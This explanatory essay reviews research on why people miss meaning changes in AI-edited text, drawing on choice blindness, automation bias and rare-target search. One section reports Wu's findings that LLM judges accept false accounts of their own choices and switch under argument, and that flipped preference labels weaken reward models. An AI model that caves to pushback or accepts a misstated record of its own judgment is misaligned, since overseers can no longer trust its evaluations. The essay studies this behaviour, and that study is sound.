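Christensen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Grammar is background in sentence processing*, tested whether readers notice a missing word less often when its job is mainly grammatical. The Danish sentences, translated here, included pairs such as "I have got bought a pair of new mugs", where "got" is an auxiliary verb, and "I have got a pair of new mugs", where it is the main verb. In one experiment, 32 people read sentences twice and reported words that had disappeared. They noticed missing lexical words, such as main verbs, more often than missing grammatical words, such as auxiliaries.

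Christensen and colleagues report that, in sentences without a focusing word such as "only", the odds of noticing a missing lexical word were about 1.6 to 3.3 times the odds of noticing a missing grammatical one. If readers noticed half of the missing grammatical words, they would notice between 61% and 77% of the lexical ones. Focus made no measurable difference in this experiment, so its effect on nouns may not carry over to every kind of change.

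An earlier experiment used deletions more like a lost hedge, because the sentence still read well afterwards. *Eksperimentelt design og dets konsekvenser for fortolkningen af stimuli* ("Experimental design and its consequences ..."; Christensen, 2015) compared the effect of removing a pronoun with that of removing an article from the same place in a sentence. For example, "one's examiner" or "an examiner" became "examiner", which is acceptable in Danish. The 32 readers noticed the missing pronouns significantly more often than the missing articles.

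Pronouns usually carry more meaning than articles, so readers may have noticed missing pronouns because removing them changed the sentence more. Christensen chose vague pronouns to limit this problem but doubted that any design could remove it entirely. The Danish articles also had to come from a very short list, which left only seven test items.

Readers might overlook a deleted "may" because it is a short auxiliary and rarely the point of the sentence. A reader who wants to know what happened to absences is looking for "reduced". If the Danish results apply, "may" should be easier to miss than "perhaps", an adverb, and both should be easier to miss than a phrase with its own nouns, such as "in most cases".

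This is an inference, however, because none of these experiments deleted hedges. There is also good reason to doubt it, because deleting "may" turns a possibility into a fact, which usually changes the meaning far more than deleting an article does. The listeners who forgot whether a sentence was active or passive still remembered what it meant, and readers who care how sure a writer is may well remember that too. A doctor who reads that a drug "may cause" a reaction, for example, has more reason to remember the "may" than someone skimming a newsletter. Experimenters could easily test this by deleting hedges from one set of sentences and equally short words that don't affect certainty from another.

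### Proofreading without the original

Proofreaders often have only one version of the text, so whether they can catch an error depends on the signs it leaves there. Software can find a misspelling such as "absenses" from the word alone, but catching a wrong word that is correctly spelled requires reading the sentence. Catching a false statement requires knowing the facts, and nothing in the text shows that a "may" is missing.

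Readers miss many errors even in plainly ungrammatical sentences. Huang and Staub (2021) review experiments on this in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*. The question "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" followed some of the sentences. In the experiments on missing and repeated words, ordinary comprehension questions followed twice as many sentences, to discourage people from treating the whole exercise as proofreading.

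| Type of error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Two words swapped | "The boy on sat the school bus" | about 86% |
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | about 90% |

Readers noticed the repeated noun about twice as often as the repeated "the", although both are equally ungrammatical. The length of "the" and its grammatical role do not fully explain this difference. In another experiment that Huang and Staub describe, people reading sentences aloud left out one of the repeated words more than 30% of the time for "the the" but less than 5% of the time for "one one".

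Readers who looked directly at both instances of "the" noticed the repetition only 66% of the time, so skipping over words does not fully explain why people miss these errors. When readers missed an error, their eyes moved as if the sentence had been correct. In the Glasgow experiment, by contrast, readers' eyes slowed on changes they did not report. This may be because the Glasgow students had just read another version and were looking for a mismatch, while these readers saw only one version and were mostly reading to understand it.

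Huang and Staub favour an explanation in which readers infer what the writer meant. The idea is that any text may contain slips, made by the writer or by the reader's own eyes, and that the mind works back from the words on the page to the most probable message. In terms of probability:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a certain message, given the words as read. It is proportional to how probable that message was in the first place, multiplied by how easily a slip could have turned it into the words on the page. Both are high for a repeated "the", because the correct sentence is a very likely message and the reader could easily have seen the second "the" by mistake. A repeated noun is harder to explain as a slip.

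Readers make similar inferences about meaning. In research that Huang and Staub summarise, people took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had left out "to". They were much less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because writers drop words more often than they add them. People also tended to take "The ball fell from the floor to the table" to mean that the ball fell from the table to the floor. Some of these experiments asked questions that may have encouraged charitable interpretations, so it is unclear how often people make these inferences in ordinary reading.

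This kind of charitable reading could easily hide the contradiction between reason and conclusion in Claude Haiku's edit of the self-driving-car essay. A reader who expects the two to agree may misread the reason as supporting the conclusion.

Readers' expectations about errors also matter. When an experiment contained many implausible sentences, people more often took each one literally instead of reinterpreting it as a slip. This suggests that someone who has just seen several polished, accurate edits will be more inclined to treat an odd sentence as a slip.

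### Attention, familiarity and one's own text

Readers miss some errors because their minds wander. In one experiment that Huang and Staub discuss, readers who missed an error had been less affected by how common the preceding words were, which suggests they were not fully processing the text. However, those errors were glaring, such as words moved from one end of a sentence to the other. When the errors were smaller, readers who missed one had read that sentence at their normal speed.

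Slower readers did somewhat better overall. Across readers, the correlation between reading time and success rate was 0.34 for swapped words and 0.26 for a repeated "the", though the second was only marginally significant. Reading slowly is not enough on its own. In a small study, 17 beginning readers aged seven and eight read very slowly and looked at most of the words, but reported an error in only 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the". They reported errors in correct sentences about as often, so they could not detect the repetition at all. Telling reviewers to "read carefully" may therefore help less than hoped if it only slows them down.

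Familiarity changes how people read. The Glasgow students took 24% less time to read each passage the second time, and their eyes stopped less often and moved further between stops. They were looking for changes and found most of them. In an earlier experiment, readers who had not been asked to look for changes read a text twice and afterwards said they hadn't noticed any substitutions, although in some passages a synonym had replaced a word. This suggests that people who reread a text without looking for changes can miss substitutions completely, but it isn't evidence that rereading hides changes of meaning, because synonyms are the changes that matter least.

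Familiarity could either help or hurt a proofreader. Someone who knows the text can compare it with what they remember and does not have to work out what it is about. But they also look directly at fewer words, and readers catch fewer errors in words they skip. Which effect is larger probably depends on the error, since knowing the argument should help a proofreader notice a reversed conclusion but do little to help them notice a repeated "the".

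Authors are the readers most familiar with a text. The psychologist Kenneth Goodman wrote in 1967 of a skilled reader going over his own paper and "always missing the same misprints". Goodman thought that readers sample a few cues from the page and guess the rest. Huang and Staub reject most of this theory, because eye-tracking has since shown that skilled readers look directly at most words and slow down almost immediately at many anomalies. Many published writers will still recognize the experience Goodman described.

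The inference account explains this differently. Authors know what they meant, so they start out assigning the intended message a very high probability and need more evidence from the page to notice that the text says something else. This could also apply to AI edits. Unlike a reader who never saw the original, an author who wrote "perhaps not ready" may read "not ready", supply the "perhaps" from memory and approve a stronger claim than they intended.

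On the other hand, authors have the best chance of catching a change to a claim they care about, because they know which qualifications they included on purpose and which they included out of habit. The experiments described here can't show which tendency is stronger, because participants read sentences that somebody else had written. Testing this would require authors and strangers to check the same AI edits with the same access to the originals.

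### From one word to a rewritten page

The hit rates of 66% and 78% are the closest figures for reviewers from these experiments, but they don't measure how many meaning changes people catch in AI-edited text, because the Glasgow students were looking for any change of wording. Some of their hits were changes like "rucksack" to "backpack", which a reviewer of an AI edit should accept.

A single changed word also stands out because everything around it is the same. When a model has rewritten a whole page, nearly every sentence differs from the original, so noticing a difference helps little. The reviewer has to decide whether each new sentence makes the same claim as the old one, and people could be much better or much worse at that than at noticing that "hat" has become "cap". Only the English and French experiment changed all the words, and there too the reader had only a sentence to compare.

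The laboratory conditions were favourable for noticing changes in other ways. The students knew that there might be a change, and half the passages had one. They compared versions half a second apart, while a writer may have drafted the text an hour or a week before reviewing the edit. A reviewer who receives a fluent page with two altered claims has less reason to suspect a change and much more to remember. However, real reviewers may care far more about their text than the students cared about the test passages, and they can reread a sentence as often as they like.

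A full rewrite might also be easier to notice in one respect, because small shifts in the same direction can add up. A writer may sense that a page has become more confident or less angry without being able to point to a sentence that changed. Heavy AI users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues did report that their essays were less in their own voice. Experiments that test whether people notice a single changed word can't measure this kind of impression.

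## Experiments that secretly alter people's own answers and statements

Writers should be better than the readers in laboratory experiments at noticing changes to their text, because they know what they meant. Psychologists have tested this by secretly changing people's answers and then asking them to explain the altered answers. Many people explain the new answer as if it were their own. Psychologists call this failure to notice that one's own earlier choice or answer has been replaced "choice blindness."

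In the original 2005 experiment, participants looked at photographs of two women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone praising a woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

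People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so later experiments altered answers that should matter more to them.

### Reversed opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general moral principles, and the other half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic "ought to be forbidden" as a means to combat crime and terrorism.

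Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued paper slip that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their unchanged ratings were next to the reversed statements, including one that surveillance "ought to be permitted". The experimenter asked them to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each position ("so you do agree that...").

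Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed news issues. These figures include reversals that they didn't point out at the time but claimed, when asked afterwards, to have noticed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

People with more extreme ratings caught more reversals, but they still missed 31% of those that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. Holding strong opinions in general may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a writer would catch a reversed claim.

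Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing their original answers. The raters agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar test before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. Three trained magicians, posing as political researchers, approached people in Buenos Aires and switched their completed questionnaires. The 56 participants detected 40% of the altered answers.

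The researchers also ran an online version with 2,472 people. The website showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had moved to a mild position on the opposite side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, then chose whether to change it. They left 55% of the altered answers unchanged.

The Argentine participants also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 45%, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of about 0.8. The Glasgow students who looked for changed words had a similar d′ but a c close to zero. The Argentine participants therefore seem to have been about as good as the students at detecting alterations, but much more reluctant to object. The comparison is loose because people may want to change an answer without having spotted an alteration.

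Supporters of the governing party more often caught changes to statements about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters more often caught changes to statements about government corruption. People caught about a quarter of the changes to statements on which they had only weak opinions. Authors are probably better at catching changes to their central claims than to the qualifications around them.

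### Memories and misdeeds

Eyewitness claims, such as that a kidnapper wore glasses, can be more definite than opinions. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. While participants were busy with another page, an experimenter peeled off a sticker that held their answers and filled in new ones underneath. Participants corrected 61% of the 161 altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one.

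In an experiment first published in 2016, Cochran and colleagues had people watch a man steal a car stereo and then pick him out of a police-style line-up of six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different face from the line-up and asked how they had chosen it. Over half of them didn't notice the switch. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the switch picked a different face from their original choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it.

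Poor memory could explain part of this difference, because someone who barely remembers the thief is more likely both to miss the switch and to choose differently the second time. However, Stille and colleagues note that 57% of the people who missed the switch and changed their choice picked the face that the researchers had falsely presented as their first choice. Only about 20% would have done so if they had chosen at random from the other five faces, so the false record probably changed what some of them remembered.

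Smaller alterations can have a similar effect. In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) tested 180 students on a slideshow about a stolen wallet. They answered ten questions on 15-point scales, and Cochran moved three of the answers by four points before showing them back to the students. When the students answered again, their memories had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was larger when Cochran presented the answers as another participant's, so believing they were their own did not make the students more suggestible. The 2016 paper used the same kind of slideshow and scales in one experiment, but Stille and colleagues point out that it measured detection too loosely to show whether the shift depended on participants missing the alteration.

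These results suggest that a writer who approves a strengthened claim may later remember having meant it, and so be less likely to catch the problem in the next draft. The effect has limits, though. Rieznik and colleagues told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, and this did not significantly change how they intended to vote.

People are much better at noticing changes to facts about their own past. In *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* (2013), 67 people filled in a questionnaire about breaking rules, and the researchers altered two of each person's answers. Cochran and colleagues explain that "never" might be changed to "sometimes" in an answer about shoplifting. At first, participants missed only 15% of the alterations. Most people know whether they have ever shoplifted, and have good reason to object to a false confession. But when the researchers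 waited a week before questioning a second group, that group missed 36%.

Delay affects choice blindness, but forgetting doesn't fully explain it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked, and the researchers then altered three ratings by three points on a 10-point scale. Participants missed nearly 41% of the alterations. After a short interval, the researchers told them that some ratings had been wrong and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. Many evidently remembered enough to reject the false rating but had not used that memory when they saw it.

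### Swapped judgments of AI responses

People did much worse when the text was not their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better one in each pair, a task that AI companies use to train chatbots. For ten of the pairs, the next page asked them to justify their choice. It showed the response they had picked in six cases, but in the other four it showed the one they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

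Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The rate would probably be higher for authors, because these participants had not written the responses and may have had little reason to prefer one to the other. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

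Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had chosen. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the results. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the response the participant had originally chosen. In 21% it fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5% it was too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). People whose reasons fitted the original had at least remembered something about it, although they may not have noticed the swap. Counting them as detections would raise the rate from 9% to 43.5%, close to the rate at which Hall and colleagues' participants corrected reversed principles.

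AI companies also use language models as judges in place of people, so Wu tested 15 models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

Unlike the human participants, the models still had both responses and their own earlier answer, so the test was more like reviewing an edit with the original available. Some of the models seem to have relied more on their stated reasons than on the responses. When Wu had them name their choice without giving reasons, the share of false accounts accepted by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, but six remained almost perfect.

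Disagreement affected the models much more. In another condition, the message correctly described the model's choice but argued that the other response was much better. The median switching rate across the 13 models with valid data was 91%. Switching doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to notice anything, but a judge that gives in so easily is a weak check. Wu tested models well behind the best available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

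Wu's last experiments concern what happens if wrong choices enter the training data. Companies use people's choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is a response's score and σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Wu took a public dataset of about 161,000 pairs, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and trained two small reward models on the results.

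Accuracy here means how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. In the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% by 4.5 points. The average gap between the two responses' scores shrank much faster. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved it in the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it in the larger one.

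A simplified calculation shows why the two measures diverge. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. The score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped, A wins only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the best-fitting gap falls to about 0.66. A still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the reward models lost nearly all of their useful signal, but flipping the easiest 30% did much less damage. In a final test, the reward models chose from up to 64 candidate responses. A model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than picking at random, though the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Flipping half the labels at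 random removes all the information in them, and the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of eight whatever the scores measure, so rising scores are not evidence of better responses.

This doesn't show that real training data contain so many wrong labels. In the human experiment, the website recorded each person's real choice before displaying the wrong response. The experiment suggests that people would rarely catch a recording error if they saw one, but it didn't measure how often such errors occur.

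### Noticing without reporting

People may notice these alterations and keep quiet, so researchers usually end by asking increasingly specific questions. Hall and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the survey, then whether anything about it had seemed odd. Finally, they demonstrated the trick and asked whether participants had suspected anything like it. They counted a reversal as corrected if a participant claimed at any stage to have felt something was wrong and could point to the altered statement. They argue that this method probably overstates detection, because people would rather claim to have been suspicious than admit to having defended the opposite of their own view.

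Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection more directly. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and eight times a screen later presented the rejected photograph as their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30.

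Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but later identified 84% on the sheet, including 83% of those they had not reported. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils widened at swapped photographs whether or not they said anything. Some assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never reported a swap, nine said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

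People also became more willing to speak up as the swaps accumulated. Only ten of the 41 people reported the first swap at the time, although 31 identified it later. An author who reviews a single AI edit may therefore be at the stage when people are most likely to blame themselves.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that many people who don't seem to notice a swap do in fact notice it. Their evidence is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened at these swaps too. They may have noticed the swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their pupils may have responded to something they were not aware of.

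The Argentine participants' average confidence was 74 out of 100 in the altered answers that they left as they were, compared with 80 in unaltered answers at a similar point on the answer scale. Rieznik and colleagues think that people detected these alterations unconsciously. But a faint conscious doubt would have produced the same result, and could also explain why some Glasgow students lingered on changes they did not report.

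This dispute is about how well people know their own minds, which matters more to psychologists than to someone who receives an AI-edited letter. The writer may notice that a claim has become stronger, assume they wrote it that way, and send the letter. The recipient then reads the stronger claim, so the review has failed just as it would have if the writer had noticed nothing.

Writers who don't notice a change need a better way to compare the two versions, while those who notice but say nothing need a reason to trust their doubts. Such silence may be less common with AI editing than it was in these experiments, because writers know that a program has changed their text. They can attribute an unfamiliar sentence to the program instead of doubting their memory, and they can correct it without contradicting a researcher.

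### Altered details in people's own prose

Most of these experiments replaced a whole answer or photograph and did not show people the original. A light AI edit changes a few words in a longer text, which should be harder to notice than a reversed opinion. But people who use an AI editor expect changes and can often reopen their draft, while the participants had no reason to suspect a change. It is unclear which difference matters more.

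Experiments on witness statements are the closest match to a light edit. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017), students watched a film of an assault at a bus stop and typed an account of it. An experimenter secretly changed up to four details in each account, such as changing the victim's build from overweight to normal weight. Students later reread the account and answered questions about ten details, including the altered ones.

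| Time between writing and review | Details altered | Noticed during the review | Noticed then or when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 82 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 108 | 75% | 88% |
| About a month | 78 | 37% | 54% |

Across the three experiments, 101 students each answered questions about six unaltered details, and they wrongly suspected only 23 in total. One of the altered details was different in the month-long experiment, but the drop remained when the researchers compared only the details that all three experiments shared.

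The students who reviewed their accounts within two days were much better at noticing changes than the people who defended reversed opinions. They had chosen the words themselves, and they could check each detail against their memory of the film. Unlike ordinary reviewers, they also had an interviewer who asked about each altered detail in turn. For example, a student who was asked to estimate the weight of a victim described in the altered account as normal-sized had good reason to think about her size.

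Sagana and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a researcher made six changes while transcribing people's spoken statements, then told the speakers to look for mistakes. Those who read the statement aloud themselves caught 72% of the changes, but those who listened to the researcher read it caught only 15%. People who check an edited draft by having software read it to them may also miss many changes.

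People usually review an AI edit soon after writing the draft, so the 74% figure is probably more relevant than the 37%. It may still be too high for AI edits, because the altered details were all concrete facts about people, places and actions. A deleted "perhaps" may be harder to notice, because the writer can only try to remember how sure they were and can't picture it the way a witness can picture the victim.

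## Studies of people checking automated systems

Unlike the witnesses whose statements Sagana and colleagues altered, people who review an AI edit have often used the editor before, and its previous edits may all have been fine. Psychologists studied this situation long before language models existed, mostly with people who monitor instruments or search images.

Studies of people checking automated systems distinguish two problems. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. A writer who skims an edited letter because the last twenty were fine is complacent. An example of automation bias is a writer who reads that the new rota "reduced" absences, remembers having been unsure about that, and decides that the AI is probably right.

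*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) applies the terms "error of omission" and "error of commission" to the resulting mistakes in military decisions. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission by acting on the machine's incorrect advice. Approving an AI edit that changes a claim is closer to an error of commission, even if the writer never noticed the change, because the writer has adopted something the machine produced.

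### The spelling-checker experiment

Of these studies, the one closest to AI editing is about twenty years old. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues asked 65 university students to improve a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The researchers also split the students into two groups by their verbal scores on university admissions tests.

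The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. On the errors it flagged, the checker helped students with low verbal scores do about as well as those with high scores.

On errors the checker missed, the students with high verbal scores did best when it was off. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the other group. They seem to have assumed that text without a wavy line was correct, which is an error of omission.

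Both groups did far worse on the passages that were already correct when the checker was on, because they followed its advice and introduced errors. Verbal ability made no significant difference. Such advice can also change a text's meaning. The researchers describe how Word could lead a writer to change "Multiple regression was run" to "Multiple regressions were run", which turns the name of a statistical method into a claim that someone ran several analyses.

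The San Mateo Daily Journal reported total errors for the 33 undergraduates. Those with high verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The researchers had chosen the letter's contents so that the software was wrong about ten of the 15 planted items, and it would do much better on an ordinary letter. Two of the averages exceed 15, so the totals probably include mistakes beyond the planted items. Each average comes from only about eight students.

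The finding that good writers can lose their advantage is still relevant to AI editing. People have more reason to trust a modern language model than Word 2003, because the model makes far fewer spelling mistakes. However, the students were judging grammar in somebody else's letter, and software is a better authority on grammar than on what a writer meant.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and alternated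 between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

Later research supports the finding that people check a system less when it performs steadily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey found that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and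 instructions do not prevent automation bias.

It is less clear whether time pressure makes people worse at checking automated systems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

Encouragingly, someone who checks a single edited letter is in some ways like the people who only monitored the system, while someone who approves edits between meetings is more like those who were also flying the plane. But a malfunction shows on the simulator's display, and a deleted hedge doesn't show in the edited text, so undivided attention may help less with prose.

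Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "complacency", which sounds like a character flaw, is often the wrong explanation for mistakes people make with computer aids. They attribute many of these mistakes to complex decisions under uncertainty, in which a person's use of the computer depends on the case, their own skill and the design of the system. A writer with fifty edits to approve has to decide which ones to check closely. Spending less time checking a program that is usually right may be a reasonable decision, even if the writer sometimes misses an error as a result.

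### When real errors are rare

Even reviewers who look closely may miss changes in meaning if most edits are harmless. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though finding them is their only task. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

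*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical practice, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common.

Much of the low-prevalence effect comes from a higher threshold for reporting a target. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, hits and false alarms typically both fall, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report anything. They also give up sooner when they have found nothing. The equivalent for a reviewer of text would probably be skimming.

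A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. Let p be the share of edits that change the meaning. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should report an edit only if

P(this much suspicion | meaning change) / P(this much suspicion | harmless edit) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

As p falls, the right-hand side grows, so the reviewer should require more suspicion. The effect is large for the reviewer in the earlier invented example, who had a d′ of 1.5. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the best thresholds give these results:

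| Share of edits that change the meaning | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 10% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1% | under 0.1% |

In the invented document, 10% of the 40 edits changed the meaning. A reviewer using the threshold that gives the most correct judgments would judge about 91% of the edits correctly but catch only about one of the four meaning changes. If missing a meaning change is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is lower, which brings the hit rate back up to 77% but produces about eight false alarms. A reviewer who has not thought about how much harm a miss would do may therefore use a threshold that is much too high for a contract or a medical letter.

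Any particular kind of meaning change is rarer than meaning changes overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any single sign of cancer is much rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, a reviewer might see a softened tone every day but a reversed argument only once a year.

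Trying harder may not help much. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have little voluntary control over the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) seriously challenges this account. People who could correct their last response caught many of their own misses. They had seen the target but answered too quickly, out of a habit of answering "no". This is encouraging for writers, who can reopen an edit before they send it. Hasty answers probably don't explain all of the effect, since a specialist reading a mammogram has more time to reconsider than someone pressing a key in a laboratory.

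All of these results come from images, and a gun in a suitcase is much easier to define than a change in tone. That difference could reverse the effect. When clear examples of a category become rarer, people start to include things they would previously have let pass, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who rarely sees a real meaning change might start objecting to harmless synonyms. Nobody seems to have tested which tendency is stronger in people who review edited text.

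### Deliberately wrong advice

Recent experiments measure automation bias by giving people AI advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

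The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from the AI's errors. But the trial had no group working without AI, so the lower scores could mean that the errors misled doctors who would otherwise have been right, or only that the doctors who were shown errors got less help than the others.

An older trial did measure how clinicians performed alone. Their accuracy on three diagnoses was 73.0% without AI, McKnight's Senior Living reported. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one, so the biased advice misled clinicians who would have been right on their own. When the biased model also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement over the biased model alone.

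Accepting a machine's output can be a good policy on average and still fail when checking matters most. In another trial with simulated consultations, AI assistance raised doctors' accuracy from 67% to 83%, even though they adopted some of its incorrect suggestions.

People also seem to defer more to an AI recommendation if they see it before forming their own judgment, as doctors and laypeople did in research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Writers who check AI edits to their own drafts should therefore have an advantage over a manager who receives only the edited report, because they formed their judgment first.

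Forming a judgment first does not always help, however. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model and answer those five again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group.

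People learned which model to distrust when they were told the correct answer after each conversation, relying on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Writers rarely get this kind of feedback. The recipient of a letter can't point out that it is worded more confidently than its author intended. If the author misses the change, nothing reveals the AI's mistake, and each such letter may look like further evidence that its edits are safe.

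However, the questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly, even though each question had two options. People who were guessing had little reason to resist a fluent argument. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident of their answer. Writers are probably that confident about their main point, but not about every hedge.

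### Checking figures that an AI extracted

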